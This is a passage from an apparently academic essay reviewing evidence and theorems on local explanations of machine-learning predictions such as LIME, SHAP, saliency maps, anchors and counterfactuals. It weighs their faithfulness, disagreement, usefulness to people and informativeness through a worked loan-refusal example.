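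People who ask why a model refused someone may want different things. Räz proposes that they specify both what they want explained and what the explanation should draw on. An applicant may want the bank to explain her refusal in terms of her data, the model's internal workings or how the bank trained it. She may want to hear about the training even if she isn't interested in training itself. If the bank tells her that she missed two payments, that may be a true answer to a question about her data, but it doesn't explain why the bank trained a model that counts missed payments so heavily.

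## How well do the methods do when tested?

We could check the refused applicant's explanations by hand because the loan formula fits on one line. Nobody can do that for a deep network, so researchers have tested indirectly whether an explanation reflects the model. They have also tested whether people learn anything from explanations, because even a faithful explanation may not teach them anything.

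One way to test whether a method's explanations are faithful is to apply it to a model simple enough that we already know which features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse linear models to classify product reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words for any review. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations contained over 90% of the words the model had used. This is reassuring, but people want LIME for neural networks and large random forests, where they have no list of the words the model used to check the explanations against.

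### Saliency maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised tests that don't require knowing the correct explanation. In the first test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output layer down, and computed new saliency maps at each stage. This removes what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the networks' maps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

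The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which finds important regions using the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A map that stays the same when the model changes can't be used to answer a w-question about the model, even if it looks sensible.

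Integrated gradients produces attributions that depend on the model, but much of what people see in its maps comes from the image. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map, although the signs of the attributions no longer had any relation to the original ones. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets exactly zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map of almost any network.

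*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. When images contain two objects and only one determines the label, guided backpropagation highlights the correct object and its maps look different from those of a random network, so it passes. This is a fair defence of the method for such images, but it doesn't help someone who has a photograph of a single object and can't tell whether the map reflects the network or the object's outline. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map could still misrepresent what the model relies on.

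In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for chance results, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The paper's experiments use probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

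Probes show what information a network contains, not why it gave a particular output, so these experiments are not evidence against LIME or SHAP. For saliency maps, the paper relies on the 2018 tests. Its proposed remedy does apply to local explanations, however. An engineer could score an attribution by how well it matches the actual effects of changing the inputs, score the same method on B randomised networks, and calculate

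p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to bring p just below 0.05. Such a test would partly address Watson's complaint that software reports explanations without error rates.

### How often do the methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One remembered a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

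To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists)/k

In one study, researchers trained a network to predict COMPAS risk levels from seven facts about each defendant, and the explanation methods agreed fairly well about the top five. But any two lists of five features chosen from seven must have at least three in common, so the shared fraction could not have fallen below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71. The order of the features is more revealing, because for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants.

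Disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked large patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

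Random error probably explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual. The methods more likely disagree because they measure different things, as they did for the loan applicant. Her gradient was positive and her SHAP values were negative. Krishna and colleagues would count this as complete disagreement about signs, though both answers were correct.

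Their own results show the same pattern. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, agreed strongly. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input also agreed strongly, because both measure how much each feature's value contributed to the output. Methods that measured sensitivity disagreed with methods that measured contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as informative only between methods that measure the same thing, and recommends first checking that they explain the same output.

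Practitioners often seem to lack a principled way to choose when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When one of the conflicting explanations came from Kernel SHAP, they chose it two thirds of the time.

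Later results are similar. In a case study of German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) finds that TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME sometimes give the same feature attributions that differ in size and even in direction. The paper treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. This is reasonable only if the methods could err independently. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both compute Shapley values, so their agreement is little evidence that Shapley values answer the user's question.

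*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares feature rankings across all borrowers, not for one person. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank that mentioned only the most important factor could therefore describe the same model quite differently depending on the method it used.

### Does the same method give the same answer twice?

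Disagreement between two runs of one method is harder to excuse, because both runs are supposed to measure the same thing. Suppose software estimates the loan applicant's SHAP values by sampling the orders in which features become known. The exact values rank income first, but collateral matters more in one of the two possible orders, so a program that sampled only one order would wrongly rank collateral first half the time. With five sampled orders, it would make this mistake in one run out of 32, and with ten, in about one out of 93. Real models have many more features, and the software also has to estimate the expected scores, so it needs many more samples.

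Researchers need to measure this noise before they blame anything else for a change in an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does so in a study of how grouping numbers such as age into ranges affects SHAP and LIME. The study runs each method repeatedly on unchanged data with different random seeds, then calls a change in an attribution large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes that repetition alone produced. A bank could use the same procedure to decide whether two applicants' explanations really differ.

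### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

Engineers often hope that an explanation will reveal a problem they have not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by building models with known flaws. For a model that judges children's age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty group. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background, and they repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the associated class, and as sound if no signal switched more than 10%.

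The similarity score for two maps was near 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the flawed model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The sound model ignored the tag, but its maps of the same X-rays still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not be confident that the model was using it. No method reliably revealed the blur.

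The engineer may also have no tagged image to look at. For three of the four methods, the flawed and sound models' maps of untagged hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. The flaw had therefore changed the maps. But the engineer has only one model, and can't compare its maps with those of a sound one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws. It also compares flawed models with sound ones, so it measures whether explanations contain information about a flaw, which an engineer might still be unable to use.

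In some of these cases the explanation may not be at fault. If an X-ray has no tag, a local explanation can leave the tag out and still be faithful, just as the rejected applicant's path through the decision tree left out a test she never reached. To find the flaw, someone has to explain the prediction for an X-ray that has the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

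| What participants saw | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the flawed model, but a rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. Only the participants who saw TCAV and had received the warning rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes, so the user must already have a suspicion. It also describes a whole class instead of one prediction.

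This matters for Watson and Floridi's game because Alice starts with a list of hypotheses. Bob can help her test for a flaw that is on her list, but if the flaw isn't there, he may answer all her questions correctly without either of them discovering it. All of these experiments also assume an honest provider, and Günther and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest one can make explanations look harmless.

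### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the image classifier badly, so that it told wolves from huskies by the snow. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky".

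At this stage, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same images with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

The students learned the classifier's reason, recognised it as bad and stopped trusting the classifier, which is what Zerilli hopes will happen. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and nearly half the students had already thought of snow. Snow is also easy to see and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. The blurred backgrounds in the later study were much harder to notice.

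Ribeiro and colleagues ran another experiment with people who were not experts. On held-out newsgroup posts, the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" scored 94.0%, and another, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6%. On religious websites they scored 57.3% and 69.0%, so the second classifier was better despite its lower score on the posts. Workers recruited online saw each classifier's explanations for a few posts and were good at choosing the better one. They also did well with explanations from a cruder method that removed the most influential words, though LIME's were more helpful. Most people know that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and they can use this knowledge to judge a classifier if they see its explanations, but not if they see only its test score.

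### Can people predict what the model will do?

Zerilli tests an explanation by whether it lets people predict the model. Watson and Floridi score its simplicity by the error in a user's predictions of the simple model offered as the explanation. Experiments usually ask people to predict the original model instead, so their mistakes reflect both the explanation's inaccuracy and their difficulty in using it.

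Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. Students saw 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Another test asked w-questions. Students saw an input, the network's output and an explanation, and predicted the output if the input changed. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by giving the true answer instead of the network's.

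One network classified film reviews and the other predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. Before the explanations, students predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% of those for income. The explanations changed these figures by the following number of percentage points:

| Method | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A similar typical case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
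| Steps that would reverse the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's effect on income was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, typical cases improved answers to the w-questions by 9.5 points, which was also significant. Those were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance if no method had any effect. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of 5 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

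Other early experiments had similarly mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes research in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture, and research in which highlighting words helped people predict a text model's output.

### What people learn from a perfect explanation

When an explanation doesn't help, it is usually hard to tell whether the explanation was wrong or people could not use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by simulating an AI, so they knew exactly what it relied on. They showed 200 people jagged curves, each with an added peak or valley that took up 15% of its length and was hard to find among random ups and downs of about the same size. The AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added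 valley in class B.

A coloured band showed which part of the curve the AI was using, but not whether it had found a peak or a valley there. For one group, the band covered the added part exactly. For the other groups it was shifted, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added part. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

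| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, but the two lower groups did clearly worse than the group with perfect explanations. Of the 51 participants given perfect explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody predicted more than 15 correctly.

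Páez thinks a surrogate need only be "true enough". In this task, an explanation that was 70% correct was not true enough, since it helped people hardly more than one that was 55% correct. Making an explanation slightly less true may therefore remove most of what a person could have learned from it, though the threshold could differ for other tasks or other kinds of error. Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the bad ones misled people or just failed to help.

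Even a perfect explanation helped fewer than half the participants to predict well, which is a difficulty for Zerilli. His standard of "significantly better than chance" doesn't specify how many people must reach it. He could reply that a coloured band is not a reason. The sentence "The AI takes a peak here as a sign of class A" is just as brief, and anyone who heard it could have predicted most of the answers. This reply seems right, and it suggests that highlighting is a poor substitute for a sentence when one is available.

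Of the 23 people who predicted best with perfect explanations, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Watson and Floridi count the ability to "predict or explain" with a model as understanding, so all 23 would qualify. Strevens requires a grasp of the correct explanation, which the 11 who didn't name the right pattern may have lacked. Some of them may have grasped it without being able to put it into words, as Strevens says of the person who plays with an orrery. Baer and colleagues accept that their question can't distinguish people who lacked this grasp from people who couldn't express it.

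People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70% group, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, although the predictions of both groups were close to guesses. With perfect explanations, 59% agreed. A bank that asks customers whether its explanations are clear would learn little about whether they understand why it refused them.

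With real methods, higher faithfulness scores do not reliably lead to better predictions by people either. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Colin and colleagues in which people learned about image classifiers from saliency maps. More faithful maps did not clearly help, and on some datasets people did worse with them, perhaps because those maps were more complicated.

### Do explanations stop people following wrong advice?

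A loan officer or doctor usually sees the model's recommendation and has to decide whether to accept it. Experiments on this situation measure whether people make better decisions, so they come closest to testing what Watson and Floridi call relevance.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of many such experiments. People who received both a model's advice and an explanation did better on average than people who received no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, which suggests that the small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate.

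Haag also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. But an average over different tasks could hide differences on particular tasks. For example, a counterfactual may be the best explanation for an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan, and no better than a list of weights for an officer who wants to know whether the model is right.

People can also make more correct decisions on average while catching fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer accepts its advice 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The officer makes 64 correct decisions by accepting good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice, 68 in total. If explanations lead the officer to accept all advice 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, the total rises to 72 + 2 = 74, but the officer catches only 2 of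 the model's 20 mistakes instead of 4. An officer who always accepted the advice would make 80 correct decisions and catch none of the mistakes.

Several studies suggest that explanations can lead people to rely more on a model's wrong predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based and example-based explanations were persuasive and often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even incorrect ones. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment on predicting income, in which lists of important features tended to make people follow the AI more when it was wrong. Both papers also describe conflicting results, and Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced this over-reliance.

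False explanations can do harm even when the AI's advice is good. Baer and colleagues report that deliberately incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds with an AI's help, and that non-experts suffered most. In a similar experiment on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse later when classifying buildings on their own, apparently because they had learned something false about architecture itself.

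Over-reliance is a more serious problem for Zerilli than poor prediction, because he wants people to use a model's reasons to judge whether its decision was justified, and a reviewer who becomes more willing to accept every decision is judging less. He could answer that his account is meant for people who know the relevant standards, such as experienced loan officers, and that many participants in these experiments don't. Expertise may well help, as it did with the birds, but a bank can't assume that it will. To find out whether explanations help its officers, the bank would have to give them some applications that the model got wrong and count how many mistakes they catch with and without explanations.

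## What has been proved about how much an explanation of one prediction can tell us?

Suppose a model has one feature. At x = 0 it returns 0, and its gradient there is 2. Both of the functions in this table fit that description:

| x | 2x | 2x + 100x² |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The gradient is correct for both models, and it predicts both outputs well for a change of 0.001. But at x = 0.1 one output is six times the other, and at x = −0.1 they have opposite signs. Someone who knows only the prediction and the gradient can't tell which model produced them, so she doesn't know how small a change must be for the gradient to predict the output well.

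Gradients depend only on what the model does extremely close to x. SHAP and integrated gradients also use the model's outputs for other inputs, but mathematicians have proved that these methods can leave the same kind of question open.

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues study attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* here if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

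Two models each take one feature, x, and their graphs are made of straight segments. We want to explain each model's output at x = 0, using x = 1 as the baseline.

| x | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 (baseline) | −1 | −1 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0 − (−1) = 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which need not be related to how the model behaves near x.

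The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near x and any number φ, we can start with a model that depends on only one feature and behaves that way near x. We then change the model's values farther from x until its average over the baseline makes the attribution equal φ. By linearity, the other features don't affect the result.

The theorem therefore applies only if the class of possible models contains such functions. Moderately sized networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can represent them. The feature must also take more than a few values, and the baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood of x. The theorem does not cover the bank's formula, whose two features are yes-or-no.

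Suppose someone sees an attribution of 1 and answers "the output rises" with probability p. She is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities always sum to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum, where each probability is the worst case over all models with the behaviour in question. This is what they mean by "no better than random guessing". The result doesn't imply that people who use SHAP on real models are wrong half the time.

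The result covers two common tasks. One is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. The other is finding spurious features, where an engineer wants to know whether the output depends on something like a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply if each criterion is either in force or not, but the inference is still unsafe because a Shapley value averages contributions that may have opposite signs and cancel out.

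*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For instance, if a model always returns 5, the attributions would have to add up to 5 even though no feature affects the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, while SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to. This is true of any one differentiable model. But their proposition uses the same size of change for a whole class of models, and the example at the start of this section seems to rule that out for rich classes. If we replace 100 with a large enough number, two models with the same gradient will differ as much as we like at any fixed distance.

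### Does the failure show up in trained networks?

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. In one example, the models are f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline is one on which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.5. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.5a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time, the attribution is negative even though a small increase in x would raise the output.

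They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the network's output would change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the table datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

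This result is less damaging to SHAP than it sounds. In the recourse test, Bilodeau and colleagues took a larger attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. But a SHAP value can be negative even when increasing the feature would help, as it was for the loan applicant's income. The test therefore covered only one poor way of reading an attribution, although the theorem applies to every way. The test is still a useful warning, because Bilodeau and colleagues found published papers in which researchers read attributions like this.

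### Asking the model directly

The proposed remedy is to state the task precisely and then run the model on the inputs that matter for it. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more, or never changes it at all. Suppose she also knows that the output can't change faster than the input, a condition called Lipschitz continuity with constant 1. Three evenly spaced queries are enough, because they put every point in the range within 0.0084 of a query. If the output changes by 0.01 or more at any point, it must also change at the nearest query, though possibly by less.

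The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect at least 90% of the models that are sensitive, with no false alarms. That many queries is practical for most models, but a hundred pixels would require too many without some further assumption about the model.

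This supports Watson and Floridi's decision to begin with what Alice wants to know. Similarly, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as extra information for someone with a decision to make. It also shows why it matters that a model is what Watson and Floridi call "forthcoming". An auditor who can run the bank's model has little reason to infer its behaviour from SHAP values.

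### Checking explanations without access to the model

A refused applicant can't run the bank's model, but applicants could pool their decisions and explanations to check whether the two are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take. They treat a local explanation as a region around x and a simple rule meant to imitate the model there. Anchors have this form, and gradients and LIME roughly do too. SHAP doesn't, because its values don't come with a region.

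To check a rule, an auditor needs to see other people in its region. If the region contains one applicant in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 applicants will contain one such person on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With much less data, any auditor will misjudge some combinations of model and explanations at least a third of the time.

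The region that an explanation covers can be tiny. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. At a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 for ten features and less than one in a billion for twenty.

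They conclude that groups of users are never in a position to audit explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. "Never" is too strong, because they also prove that auditing works when the regions are reasonably large, and they accept that people can audit anchors for tables with few features. An explanation that passes such an audit can still mislead, even though it matches the model. For example, an anchor in which Alice's poverty and race together guarantee refusal is easy to test, but a bank could choose which true rules to publish.

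### What an explanation rules out

Even an applicant who trusts the bank completely may learn little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the newer title of *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, begin with the set F of models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction leaves only those that give the same output for her, and the explanation leaves only those for which it would also be correct:

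F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the explanation is also valid

"The model refused you because it refused you" is perfectly faithful, but it removes nothing from F_predict, so Günther and colleagues call it trivial.

The loan applicant's SHAP values do remove something. She knows her score is 0, and the values −1.375 for income and −0.875 for collateral tell her that the four kinds of applicant average 2.25 and that income alone earns one point more than collateral alone. But at least two models still fit:

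| Income | Collateral | The bank's model | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 2 |

With a pass mark of 4, the bank's model requires both income and collateral. The other model would lend to her if she had a high income alone, but refuse her if she had collateral as well. If she can assume that neither asset ever lowers a score, she can rule out the other model. She can also work out that neither asset alone would reach 4 and, since the bank lends to somebody, that both together must be enough. She can therefore answer her question from the SHAP values only by combining them with something she already knew about the model.

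Ruling out some models isn't always progress. A decision tree's output is flat between its splits, so its gradient is almost always zero. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero can exclude only trees that split exactly at her own values. To discount such trivial gains, Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs, toss a coin to label each +1 or −1, find the function in the set that best matches the labels, and average the result over many repetitions:

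R(F) = E[max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)]

Here σᵢ is the coin toss for input xᵢ. An explanation is *informative* if R(F_explain) is smaller than R(F_predict).

For example, let n = 1, let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose the model is a straight line with a slope between −10 and 10. Once we know that f(0) = 0, the line that best matches a given coin toss has slope 10 or −10, and its match is 10|x|, which averages 5. If we then learn that the gradient is 2, the model must be 2x, and its average match with coin tosses is 0.

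If the model can be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after we learn the gradient. This is because a function can have slope 2 at 0 and still curve to reach any target at the sampled point.

### Which explanations are informative, and for which models

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
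|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with bounded slope and curvature |
| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual not known to be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a Lipschitz function if the new score is also given |
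| Anchor with precision exactly 1 | | A tree of any depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The results for trees of limited depth hold once the sample size n is large enough. Gradients can be uninformative even when a function's slope is limited, because the slope can still change abruptly. Even a function that stays very close to a straight line can have tiny, steep wiggles that make its gradient at x₀ uninformative.

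The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP averages over a whole population. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output over that population and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. If every feature varies continuously, a random person almost never shares such a value. A deep enough tree can therefore use its outputs on those rare inputs to produce the required SHAP values, whatever it outputs for the people in a sample. Real incomes are often rounded and many features are yes-or-no, so this proof doesn't apply directly to a typical bank's records.

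The last two rows of the table contradict the paper's original title. A perfect anchor or a nearest counterfactual is informative even about very complex models, because each describes a whole region in which the decision is the same. The usual software relies on sampling and local search, so it doesn't guarantee that an anchor is perfect or that a counterfactual is the nearest.

"Uninformative" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 and no other changes, she learns a true fact about the model, which may help her expose an error in her data. This fact doesn't count under the measure because a random sample would almost never include that exact input.

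### Certifying a neighbourhood

Someone who wants to act on a counterfactual usually needs it to hold for more than one exact input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old applicant who is told that she needs $14,000 in her account, $10,000 more than she has. She will be 34 by the time she has saved the money, but the counterfactual describes an applicant who is still 32.

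A bank can solve this by saying how far the explanation extends. Suppose that, along with the gradient at x = 0, it tells the applicant that the slope changes by at most β per unit of x for inputs within 0.1 of 0. The output at x = 0.1 must then be within β(0.1)²/2 of 0.2, the value predicted from the gradient. If β is 2, the output is between 0.19 and 0.21. If β is 200, it could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2, so the applicant knows not to rely on the gradient. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a guarantee are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, while gradients alone are not.

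The explanation cards extend this idea to counterfactuals and SHAP. According to one card, for a decision tree trained on German credit records, an applicant would get the loan with savings of 100 marks. Larger savings would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a new job might. A counterfactual with a region like this is informative however small the region is, so the card includes the region's size.

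Another card is for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. In one of the examples, SHAP values for age rise with age among the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient. Yet the model would give this patient a lower risk if he were older, because changing his age also changes the SHAP values of other features. The card therefore shows how far the predictions for these similar patients move when their ages change. If the predictions move in very different ways, the doctor can see that the trend in the SHAP values is no guide to the prediction.

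The regions are easiest to certify for models such as decision trees, because software can read a region's exact boundaries from the tree. But people need the regions least there, since they can often read the tree themselves. The band on the SHAP card comes from 50 patients, so it is evidence about similar patients, not a guarantee. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

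### How far the theorems reach

Günther and colleagues assume that the software computes every explanation exactly, and their negative results hold even if the provider has the best intentions.

The results depend on how many models the recipient has to consider. Training doesn't pick at random from all differentiable functions, and it may favour smoother ones than those in the proofs. Günther and colleagues mention research in which engineers built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. If the class of possible models is narrow enough, explanations can reveal a great deal. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proves that, for certain networks with one hidden layer, the number of gradients needed to recover the whole function doesn't depend on the number of input features. But an applicant benefits from the smoothness of her bank's model only if she knows about it,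 and she can't learn that from a gradient or a list of SHAP values alone.

Rademacher complexity also doesn't account for how likely each model is, but Alice, in the explanation game, considers some models more likely than others. If she thinks a credit model is very unlikely to reverse itself between an income of £30,000 and one of £30,100, the gradient will shift her beliefs about nearby incomes even though it rules out almost nothing. The theorems show that her confidence then comes from her assumptions about the model, but not that those assumptions are wrong.

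The results also don't establish how much we can learn from an informative explanation. A gradient determines the model completely if the curvature limit is 0, but if the limit is a million, the gradient is almost useless in practice, even though it still meets the definition of informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say where between these extremes an explanation stops being useful.

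A more basic objection is that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, so it is unfair to fault it for revealing little about others. Günther and colleagues answer that all the main methods probe the model at other inputs, so their explanations must carry some information about those inputs if they carry any at all. A better answer is that understanding why the bank refused her involves answering Woodward's w-questions, which are about other inputs. The objection is stronger when she only wants to check whether the bank used the right data.

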